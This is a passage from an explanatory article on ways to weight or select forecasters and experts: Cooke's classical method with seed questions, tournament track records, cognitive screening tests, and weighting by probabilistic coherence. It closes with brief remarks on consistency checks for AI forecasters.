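D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

An interval that contains no outcomes adds nothing to D. D is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert with correct quantiles would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

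The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The analyst takes the span of values that the experts as a group consider possible, adds a small margin, and works out what share of that span lies in each of the expert's four intervals. If those shares are r₁ to r₄ and the intervals' probabilities (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) are p₁ to p₄, informativeness is the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/rᵢ) over the four intervals. The score does not depend on whether the expert is right.

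Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and each gives 50 as the middle value for every question. They differ only in the width of their ranges. The true values are 15, 30, 38, 45, 48, 52, 57, 62, 64 and 70.

| | Wide ranges | Medium ranges | Narrow ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% quantiles | 20 and 80 | 35 and 65 | 40 and 60 |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
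| D | 1.5 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy × informativeness | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Share of the total weight | 38% | 61% | 0.5% |

The expert with narrow ranges missed six of ten true values and has almost no influence. The expert with medium ranges missed three but has more influence than the one who missed only one. With only ten questions, three misses are not strong evidence against an expert, and the medium ranges are much more useful.

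The analyst also sets a cutoff for statistical accuracy and gives zero weight to anyone below it. The analyst usually tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the weighted panel the best score on the seed questions. Any cutoff above 0.002 would remove the third expert here.

The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for each target question. Averaging the quantiles instead is easier but can badly understate uncertainty. If one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100, averaging the quantiles gives 45 to 55, a range both experts consider nearly impossible. Averaged quantiles failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined.

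### Do the weights improve the answer?

Those 33 studies took place between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than one-third of the experts were statistically accurate. Within a typical panel, the best expert's accuracy score was about 890,000 times the worst's, so an equal-weight average gives full weight to experts whose stated ranges are very poor guides to their errors.

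Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights on the combined score, which is the panel's statistical accuracy multiplied by its informativeness. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies in-sample, meaning on the same seed questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence, because the analysts had chosen the cutoff to do well on those questions.

A proper test of the weights would use the target questions, but analysts rarely learn the answers to those. Colson and Cooke therefore split each study's seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them, and averaged the results over every possible split of a given size. For example, ten seed questions can be split into eight for weighting and two for testing in 45 ways.

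| Share of seed questions used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weights won (of 33) | Typical ratio of combined scores, performance to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 100% (in-sample) | 32 | 3.36 |

Colson and Cooke prefer 80% because the weights are then close to those of the full study. At that level, performance weights won 26 times. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. Combining a slightly different measure from these studies with results from 40 earlier ones gave 54 wins out of 73. The advantage is real, but much smaller than the in-sample comparison suggests.

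The advantage of performance weights also comes entirely from narrower ranges. At 80%, their statistical accuracy was only about 75% of the equal-weight value, while their informativeness was double. The product of these two ratios is 1.5, close to the typical ratio of 1.44. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, because accuracy scores commonly vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, whereas a doubling of informativeness is unusual. A p-value of 0.5 rather than 0.6 is no reason to distrust a range. But someone designing a flood barrier might still prefer the wider ranges from equal weights, because a true value outside the range would be a disaster.

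Results also varied widely between studies. In one on biological agents, performance weights doubled the out-of-sample combined score relative to equal weights. In one named after San Diego, they reduced it to 44% of the equal-weight value, although they had scored much better in-sample. Having more experts or seed questions was not associated with better results across the studies, but having at least one good expert was. The typical ratio of performance-weight to equal-weight scores was 1.54 when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.05 and 1.14 otherwise. Weighting cannot correct for a panel in which everyone is badly overconfident. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts run the split test on their own study and consider equal weights if the advantage of performance weights disappears.

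### Clemen's objection

Colson and Cooke's tests address a challenge from Clemen, who asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) how the method performed out-of-sample and whether it encouraged experts to report honestly on every question. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended this test and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they looked at 40.

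Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert says that heads has an 80% chance, another says 20%, and the analyst weights each expert by how probable that expert's forecast made the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails the experts have equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour heads, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined chance of heads becomes

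(4/5 × 0.8) + (1/5 × 0.2) = 0.68,

which leaves only 0.32 for the tail that the analyst now tries to predict. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over all ten tosses, the test makes the weighted forecast look worse by a factor of (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.01, although the forecast from the full data was a sensible 50%.

Holding out two tosses at a time reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so Colson and Cooke's own test may also understate the advantage. But the example depends on weights that change a lot when a single answer changes, and real studies have this problem too. Removing one seed question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. With only ten seed questions, an expert's weight partly depends on which ten the analyst chose.

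Clemen's question about honesty has a less satisfying answer, because an expert who was certain of several answers could raise the accuracy score by deliberately missing a couple. With ten seed questions, an expert whose ranges contain every true value, half of them on each side of the middle estimates, scores 0.55. If one true value instead falls below the expert's range and one above, with the other eight split evenly, the score is 0.83. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, describes the underlying theory as one of "asymptotically proper" scoring rules for average probabilities. This means that honesty is the best strategy over a long run of questions, but the theory does not guarantee that for each answer in a short test.

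Cooke argues for scoring the whole set of answers together because adding up scores for single questions can miss an obvious failure. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. In practice, experts probably have little incentive to cheat, since anyone who knew the seed answers well enough to game the test would also know the subject well.

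The cutoff can shift the balance of views even though seed questions have factual answers. If experts from one school of thought tend to give narrower ranges, the cutoff will remove more of them. Publishing the equal-weight answer beside the weighted one would at least let readers see how much the weighting changed the result.

### Selecting superforecasters

Tournaments can test people on far more questions than an expert panel can. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2011. Volunteers estimated the chances of geopolitical events. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, the project ranked people after each season of about nine months and more than 100 questions, and picked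 those at the top, whom it called superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that organisers with enough money and time do the same, starting with thousands of people and keeping the top 2%. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving everyone else zero weight in the final forecast.

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is twice the squared distance between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

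Brier score = 2(p − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 100% for the wrong outcome scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Some questions are harder than others and people choose which ones to answer, so organisers usually compare each forecaster's score with other people's scores on the same question.

Separating skill from luck takes many questions. Suppose every event in a tournament has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score is 0.24 lower when an event happens and 0.56 higher when it doesn't. The better forecaster therefore ties or loses whenever at least 30% of the events fail to happen, which occurs about 32% of the time with 10 questions but only about 1% with 100.

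Even then, the top 2% of several thousand people will include some who were lucky as well as good, so the group's scores should slip somewhat in the next season. Superforecasters kept forecasting accurately, but the project also put them in teams with one another, so their later success may not be due to selection alone.

### What predicts later accuracy

Organisers who can't wait nine months need other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort these into five kinds, listed roughly from strongest to weakest:

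1. Past accuracy.
2. Agreement with other forecasters.
3. Behaviour, such as how often people update their forecasts and whether their probabilities are coherent.
4. Psychological traits, such as reasoning ability and open-mindedness.
5. Expertise, such as knowledge of the subject or professional experience.

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that, in the Good Judgment Project, people who were better at numerical and inductive reasoning, more open-minded and more politically knowledgeable made more accurate forecasts. This supports using such traits to screen forecasters. Short online training also improved accuracy by 6–11% each year, so an organiser could try training weak forecasters before excluding them.

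In 2018, during IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a research team called SAGE followed 326 volunteers who forecast 188 geopolitical questions. Tests of reasoning, thinking style and knowledge, along with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. The team then added each person's record on the first 80 questions to resolve, and predicted accuracy on the rest. The share explained rose to 57% with a scoring model that allowed for the difficulty and timing of each forecast, and to 34% with a simpler average.

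Past performance was more informative than the tests after only 20 questions. At first, however, the number of forecasts people had made was the best sign, perhaps because frequent updating reflects effort. Estimated skill became the best sign only after more than 40 questions had resolved. Among paid workers from Mechanical Turk in 2019, a track record took longer to become informative. The share explained reached 35% after 80 resolved questions and 53% after 200.

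SAGE also tried a simplified form of Cooke's idea, asking true-or-false questions about politics and comparing people's confidence with their results. This measure of overconfidence predicted forecasting accuracy inconsistently. The quiz was a poor test of the idea because its items had low internal consistency in 2018, and a shorter version the next year had no measurable consistency.

Giving more weight to forecasters with higher estimated skill improved the crowd's forecasts slightly in both years. Elaborate estimates of skill added little to simple ones, so an organiser who only wants a better average can get most of the benefit from a simple ranking.

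### A one-hour test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a much shorter way to find good forecasters. The test combines cognitive tasks with a small number of real forecasting questions, takes an hour, and explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide range of events (a correlation of about 0.87). The hour doesn't include the wait for the real questions to resolve, which has to happen before anyone can score them.

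The cognitive tasks include number series, visual patterns and problems in which people must revise a probability given new evidence. One of the most useful tasks tests for denominator neglect, the tendency to judge a chance by the number of winning cases and overlook the total. Someone who prefers a 9-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance is making this mistake.

The forecasting questions are about quantities that can be tracked over time, such as the 12-month change in US food prices in May 2024. For each question, people give five increasing answers that mark out their range of uncertainty, much as Cooke's experts do with three. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values to put the errors on a common scale. An answer that is one percentage point too high has an error of 0.5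 if past values have a standard deviation of two points. The same method works for petrol or house prices, so a tester can reuse a question with a new date.

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) examined how well the cognitive tasks alone predict forecasting accuracy. In a sample of 1,194 people who each forecast 36 quantities, combined scores on the tasks correlated at about 0.67 with later accuracy, explaining about 45% of the variance. The real forecasting questions therefore seem to add a good deal.

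The researchers also looked for ways to shorten the set of tasks. In an earlier sample of 170 people, the full set took about 103 minutes, and the average score on it correlated 0.70 with accuracy. A 17-minute selection of the tasks correlated 0.61. The researchers then simulated an adaptive test, which chooses each person's next task based on their scores so far. Most people got nearly the same tasks in the same order, so a fixed short list would work almost as well.

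The cognitive tasks are better at identifying weak forecasters than at picking out the best. Merkle and colleagues calculated how precisely each task measures people at different levels of ability, and most tasks were more precise for people below the average. This may be partly because the researchers capped scores at the highest score in the earlier sample. But the tasks may also fail to measure what separates an excellent forecaster from a competent one.

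In the study by Himmelstein and colleagues, the top 20% of people who took an hour-long test were about as accurate as superforecasters, who were already known to be good at forecasting. But only two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a requester who hired only the top quarter would turn away the other third. A requester can more safely set a low pass mark that removes the weakest forecasters, then use real questions to rank the rest.

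### From questions that resolve to questions that don't

All these methods assume that people who do well on checkable questions will also do well on the target questions. The assumption is reasonable when the two kinds of question are alike, as when SAGE used one set of geopolitical questions to predict accuracy on the next. It is less secure in Cooke's model, because analysts seldom learn the answers to the target questions and can only choose seed questions from the same field. It is weakest for questions about the distant future, such as the risk of human extinction by 2100.

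Some skill at short-term questions may carry over to long-term ones. Using base rates and revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence should help with almost any forecast, and Himmelstein and colleagues found that these abilities predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. But extinction has no base rate in the ordinary sense, and forecasters get no feedback on such questions. Success on short-term questions may also come from habits that do not suit long-term ones. Few things change dramatically in a year, so always expecting the status quo tends to work well over that period, but it could be a serious mistake over 80 years.

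The Forecasting Research Institute has tested part of this assumption. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

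This finding shows that keeping only the most accurate forecasters in this group would have left the average long-term estimate roughly where it was. That follows from the covariance equation for exclusions when accuracy is unrelated to people's estimates. The forecasters' track records therefore don't settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists about extinction. Short-term skill could still be useful for judging long-term risk, but these results can't rule that out because nobody knows which of the long-term estimates are right.

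A weak relationship could still exist. Even if all 169 people had answered every question, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a true correlation of that size might go unnoticed. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Skill may also have varied too little within the group to show a clear pattern, since superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

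The choice of short-term questions also matters. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Cautious forecasters score well on such questions, whether or not they have good reasons for their caution.

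Superforecasters and experts were both too cautious about AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts were further off.

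A requester who wanted a panel to judge the long-term risks of AI would therefore choose different people using only the AI questions than using all 38. The AI questions look more relevant, but there were only four, and their results were not independent because the same general progress in AI raised all of them. Together they are closer to one surprising result than to four, which is too little evidence to rank individual forecasters.

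Another option is to score people by how closely they agree with the group's average forecast, which requires no known outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein discuss such measures for tournaments in which outcomes arrive late or never. These scores can predict accuracy where the crowd is usually right. But it is not known whether the crowd is right about extinction, and anyone with an unusual estimate would score poorly even if the estimate was correct.

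More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to examine whether short-term accuracy predicts accuracy over five to eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If people who did well on the first 38 questions also do well in 2030, there will be more reason to trust their longer-term forecasts, although their accuracy over eighty years will still be untested.

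## Testing whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together

No one can yet score forecasts of human extinction by 2100, but a requester can already check whether a forecaster's answers contradict one another. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% by 2050 but 6% by 2100 has made a mistake, because extinction by 2050 would also be extinction by 2100. Unlike weighting people by seed questions or track record, this check doesn't require known outcomes, only two or more logically related questions.

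### Measuring incoherence

Most research on this screen uses two rules. The complement rule requires the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't to add up to one. If two events can't both happen, additivity requires the probability that one or the other happens to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Both rules hold whatever the facts turn out to be. They don't favour any opinion, because a forecaster can give an event any probability from 0 to 1 and still obey them, provided the related answers are consistent with it.

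People often break these rules. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which students judged the chance of terrorism. The probabilities they gave for attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times the probability they gave for terrorism as a whole. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, because splitting an event into named parts raises the total.

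The incoherence score measures how far a set of answers is from obeying the rules. Suppose that parties A and B are among several competing in an election that only one can win. A forecaster gives A a 0.6 chance, B a 0.3 chance, and "A or B" a 0.7 chance. The answers for A and B add up to 0.9, which is 0.2 more than the answer for "A or B". The forecaster could remove the clash by cutting A to 0.4, by raising "A or B" to 0.9, or in countless other ways. The score uses the repair that changes the answers least. If p₁ to pₙ are the stated probabilities and y₁ to yₙ are the nearest probabilities that obey the rules, then

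**incoherence score = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²]**

Here the smallest repair splits the 0.2 equally among the three answers. A and B each fall by 0.067 and "A or B" rises by 0.067, which gives 0.533, 0.233 and 0.767. The score is √(3 × 0.067²), or 0.115. If an equal split would push an answer below 0 or above 1, a computer searches for the nearest set within those limits.

Repair makes the set of answers more accurate whoever wins. If A wins, the true values are 1, 0 and 1, and the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.340 to 0.327. If B or another party wins, it falls from 0.940 to 0.927. Both falls are 0.013, the square of the incoherence score. The forecaster could therefore have done better without learning anything about the election, which is the best reason to treat incoherence as an error rather than a point of view. Individual answers can still get worse. If A wins, for instance,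 the change from 0.6 to 0.533 is a move away from the true value of 1.

The example also shows that incoherence itself may account for little of a forecaster's error. Repairing the probabilities removes 4% of the squared error if A wins and 1.4% if A loses. A requester who gives incoherent forecasters less weight is therefore assuming that they are also less accurate in other ways.

### Turning the score into a weight

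Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compared three formulas that researchers have used to turn incoherence scores into weights:

- exponential: weight = e^(−β × score)
- linear: weight = [(worst score in the group − score) / worst score in the group]^β
- rank: weight = (1 / rank)^β, where the most coherent forecaster has rank 1

The requester chooses β. Setting it to zero gives everyone equal weight, and raising it moves weight towards the most coherent people until nobody else counts. Suppose four forecasters have incoherence scores of 0, 0.05, 0.115 and 0.30. Their shares of the total weight, rounded, are:

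| Formula | β | Score 0 | Score 0.05 | Score 0.115 | Score 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 28% | 27% | 25% | 21% |
| Exponential | 10 | 51% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Exponential | 100 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear | 1 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 0% |
| Linear | 10 | 86% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Rank | 1 | 48% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Rank | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The effect of a given β depends on the formula. With the exponential formula and a β of 1, the requester hardly penalises anyone. Someone who commits the worst possible violation of additivity, by calling A certain, B certain and "A or B" impossible, scores 1.15 and still gets almost a third of the weight of a perfectly coherent forecaster. The linear formula always gives zero weight to the least coherent person, even if that person's answers barely clash. The rank formula ignores the size of the differences, so with a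 β of 1 the second most coherent person always gets half the weight of the first. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula because its results were more predictable and it allows both mild and severe weighting.

### What weighting by coherence achieved

*Aggregating Disparate Judgments Using a Coherence Penalty* (2009) made an early case for giving coherent forecasters more weight, using both simulated and real forecasts. The largest test came two years later. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues analysed nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people had given for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. People had answered different questions, so a simple average for each event would have wasted information. The researchers looked for one coherent set of probabilities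 as close as possible to everybody's answers, giving some people's answers more weight than others'.

Weighting made the result significantly more accurate than the same method without weights. But Wang and colleagues used two measures of credibility: how incoherent a person's forecasts were, and how far they were from the consensus. The second measure would penalize someone whose forecasts were coherent but unusual, so part of the gain may have come from favouring people who agreed with the crowd.

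A smaller study isolates coherence better. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) had 58 psychology students give the probability that each of four related statements was true, for each of 60 general-knowledge topics. One set was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. In one experiment, 30 students saw the four statements with one from every other topic in between. In the other, 28 students saw them one after another. Repairing answers and also weighting students by coherence improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

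Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to find out how much the weights improved accuracy. They repaired every student's answers before comparing weighted with equal averages, so the repair could not account for any difference. They then drew random groups of up to 100 students, allowing the same student to appear more than once, and repeated this 1,000 times for each experiment. They measured accuracy by the average distance between an answer and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0.

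On this measure, the error of a plain average is no smaller than the students' average error. If a statement is true and two students answer 0.6 and 0.8, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2, and the error of their average answer is 0.3, which is also the average of their errors. The covariance equation for weights therefore applies directly to the errors, and weighting helps only to the extent that the students with more weight made smaller errors.

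Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%, with most of the improvement reached by the time a group had about ten members. The gains were larger when the related statements were far apart. In that case, the weighted average was more accurate than the equal one in more than 82% of two-person groups and in all groups of 11. When the statements were side by side, it was more accurate in more than 59% of two-person groups, and was always more accurate only in groups of 27.

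The 21.4% is the best result among many combinations of formula, β, group size and layout. It came from the rank formula with a β of 100 and groups of 100, far more people than took part in either experiment. Repeated draws from the same 58 students also cannot show how well the method would work with other people.

The gains above came from weighting each answer by the student's coherence on that same topic. Collins and colleagues also weighted each answer by the student's average incoherence on the other 59 topics, as someone screening forecasters would if coherence were a lasting trait. This produced only small improvements when the related statements were far apart, and almost no reliable ones when they were side by side.

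Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found the same pattern. Some participants stated probabilities directly, while others compared events and the researchers worked out probabilities from the comparisons. Repairing the answers improved accuracy every time. Weighting by coherence also helped, but more on the questions the researchers used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. These results support giving less weight to answers where they clash much more than they support dropping a person from every question because some of that person's answers clashed.

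### Why coherent answers tend to be more accurate

Collins and colleagues offer two explanations, and which one applies affects how a requester should ask the questions.

In some tasks, coherence is a sign of knowledge. A student who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "one of the two". These answers obey additivity even if the student has never heard of it, because correct answers are always coherent. A student who doesn't know has to guess all three probabilities, and the guesses may not add up. Collins and colleagues call this the diagnostic route from coherence to accuracy.

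This would explain why spacing the questions helps, even though it makes coherence harder. When the statements appear side by side, a student who understands additivity can add two guesses and get a perfect score without knowing anything about the moon landing. If dozens of other statements separate them, most students won't remember their earlier guesses, but those who know the answer will still be consistent.

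Suppose that 30 of 100 people know an answer and all 30 give coherent probabilities. If the questions appear together and 50 of the other 70 make their guesses add up, only 38% of the coherent people know the answer. If the questions are spaced apart and just ten of the 70 manage it, 75% of the coherent people know the answer. Spacing the questions therefore makes coherence a better sign of knowledge. It also makes it harder for people who know about the screen to pass it by arithmetic.

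In other tasks, people reach the right answer by applying the laws of probability, so coherence contributes to accuracy. Collins and colleagues tested this using data from four experiments in which 2,858 people answered questions about a fictional island with two species of turtle. The species look identical but differ in how often they carry certain forms of a gene. Participants learned some of the probabilities and had to work out the rest.

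For example, suppose 20% of the turtles belong to species B, 70% of species B carry a certain form of the gene, and 40% of the other species do. The share of all turtles with that form is

(0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.46,

and the chance that a turtle with it belongs to species B is 0.14/0.46, or about 30%. Anyone who combines the given numbers coherently gets the right answer, and no other knowledge of turtles would help.

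Weighting by coherence cut the average error by up to 38% in these experiments. Coherence on one kind of question also helped identify accurate answers on another, more than it did in the general-knowledge study. This fits the causal explanation, because someone who can do one calculation with Bayes' theorem can probably do a similar one. Knowing who walked on the moon is much weaker evidence that a person can answer a chemistry question.

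For a task like the turtle problem, a requester should make the logical connections between the questions as clear as possible, since anything that makes people more coherent should also make them more accurate. For factual questions, the requester may do better to hide the connections. Forecasting probably combines both kinds of task, because a forecaster needs to know about the parties in an election and to combine the evidence properly. Collins and colleagues did not test how to arrange questions for tasks that combine the two.

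### Does coherence identify good forecasters in general?

In several early studies, published between 1987 and 1994, Wright, Ayton and others found no consistent correlation between people's coherence and their accuracy. This suggested that coherence doesn't predict accuracy, but Collins and colleagues reject that conclusion for two reasons.

They argue that the studies had too few participants to detect a relationship reliably. By a standard calculation, a researcher needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. A study with 30 people will usually miss both. Its failure to find a correlation is weak evidence that none exists, but the small sample is not a reason to believe there is one.

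They also object that the studies measured coherence and accuracy differently. The researchers squared the errors when scoring accuracy, so forecasts that were too high and too low both counted against a person. But they averaged the coherence violations without squaring them, so opposite violations cancelled out. Someone whose probabilities for an event and its complement added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another would have had an average violation of zero and looked perfectly coherent.

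Later studies did find that coherent people were more accurate, and superforecasters have done better than other forecasters on tests of coherence. The most direct evidence comes from the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* to test how well people understand and apply the laws of probability. It covers the complement rule, how the probability of two events together relates to the probability of each alone, and ordering rules, such as the rule that a later deadline cannot make an event less likely.

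In three forecasting tournaments that paid for accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. The scale also explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other psychological or demographic measure that Ho and colleagues collected.

Ho and Budescu (2020) reported that, among 243 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, scores on an earlier version of the scale had a correlation of −0.41 with forecasting error. The scale accounted for about 17% of the variation in error, more than tests of numeracy or reflective thinking did. When the researchers kept only the most coherent forecasters, that group's average forecast was more accurate than those from any other method based on people's behaviour or test scores. Only one of the purely statistical methods of combining everyone's forecasts did better.

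Both results support using a coherence test as one part of a screen for forecasters, but with a correlation of −0.41, the test can misjudge many individuals. When people took it again a week later, the correlation between their scores was 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the version, so a person close to the pass mark could easily fail one week and pass the next. A record of past forecasts, where one exists, remains the better guide, as Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) note in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*.

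The scale and the study by Collins and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why the scale succeeded while coherence on 59 topics was only a weak predictor of a student's accuracy on the next. The moon-landing questions mainly measured which facts a student knew, and knowing facts about one topic does not help with another. The questionnaire tests whether people understand the rules of probability, which are useful for almost any forecast. If this explanation is right, a requester would do better to screen people with a separate test of probability than to count their contradictions on unrelated questions of fact.

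### Coherent and wrong

Any answer can belong to a coherent set, including a badly mistaken one. Four imaginary people answer the questions about the moon landing as follows:

| | Knows the answer | Certain it was Aldrin | Leans towards Armstrong | Answers 0.5 to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong was first | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Armstrong was not first | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Aldrin was first | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
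| One of the two was first | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Incoherence score, complement rule | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Incoherence score, additivity | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Average error | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The person who is certain that it was Aldrin has the largest error but a perfect score on both rules. The person who leans towards Armstrong is much more accurate but gets less weight. Raising β makes this worse, because nearly all the weight then goes to people with perfect scores, whether they are right or wrong. In the general-knowledge study, Collins and colleagues found that strong weighting lowered the average error but made the weighted group slightly more likely to do worse than an equally weighted average. Most of the students who were coherent and certain were right, but the few who were wrong had very large errors.

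A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the complement rule but breaks additivity. Forecasters often use 0.5 to mean they have no idea, which Karvetski and colleagues call the "fifty–fifty blip". When the researchers left the complement rule out of the incoherence score and relied on additivity, their weighted averages became more accurate.

That remedy doesn't work for every set of questions. In the turtle experiments, answering 0.5 to every question satisfies Bayes' theorem, since 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5. Four participants did this, and with a β of 100 they were enough to make groups of 100 less accurate than groups of 25 in one version of the task. Strong weighting gives such a person a large share of the influence, and larger groups are more likely to include one. If one participant in 350 answers 0.5 throughout, about 7% of random groups of 25 will include at least one such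 person, compared with 25% of groups of 100.

A requester could remove people who give the same number throughout, but Collins and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Someone who has no information may also have good reason to answer 0.5. A better approach is to choose questions on which a lazy answer is incoherent, as in the additivity test about the moon landing.

The screen also favours people who are certain. Someone who is sure of an answer can easily repeat 0 or 1 an hour later, while someone who thinks the chance is about 0.37 may say 0.35 and then 0.4. If people on one side of a dispute are more certain than people on the other, weighting by coherence can move the average towards them, even though neither rule favours a side. On quiz questions the truth is always 0 or 1, so favouring certainty usually helps. It could do harm on a question such as the risk of a nuclear war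 this century, where a careful forecaster may have good reason to stay unsure.

All-or-nothing exclusion would increase these risks. Collins and colleagues suggest a rule that keeps everyone with an incoherence score of zero and drops everyone else, but leave it for future research. A cutoff at exactly zero would exclude people who had only rounded their answers. Someone who gives 0.33 to each of two events and 0.67 to "one or the other" has a score of 0.006. In the turtle experiments, Collins and colleagues therefore treated any score up to 0.01 as zero.

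Keeping all the forecasters and adjusting their answers may achieve much of the benefit expected from excluding some of them. Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts learned how common each tribe was and how 12 clues, such as the language the man spoke, related to each. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to one and then averaged them across analysts. Averaging probably accounts for much of this drop, because some analysts guessed too high and others too low. The right answer also followed from the numbers in the case, as with the turtles, so the method may help less with real intelligence questions.

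### Beyond the laws of probability

Simple logical checks stop being useful once nearly everyone passes them, as has happened with leading AI forecasters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that AI systems with more consistent forecasts also had better Brier scores, and that checks based on conditional probability were the most informative. But *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a study of newer AI agents by FutureSearch, a company that develops forecasting systems, found that the leading agents rarely fail simple logical checks, which now catch only very bad forecasters.

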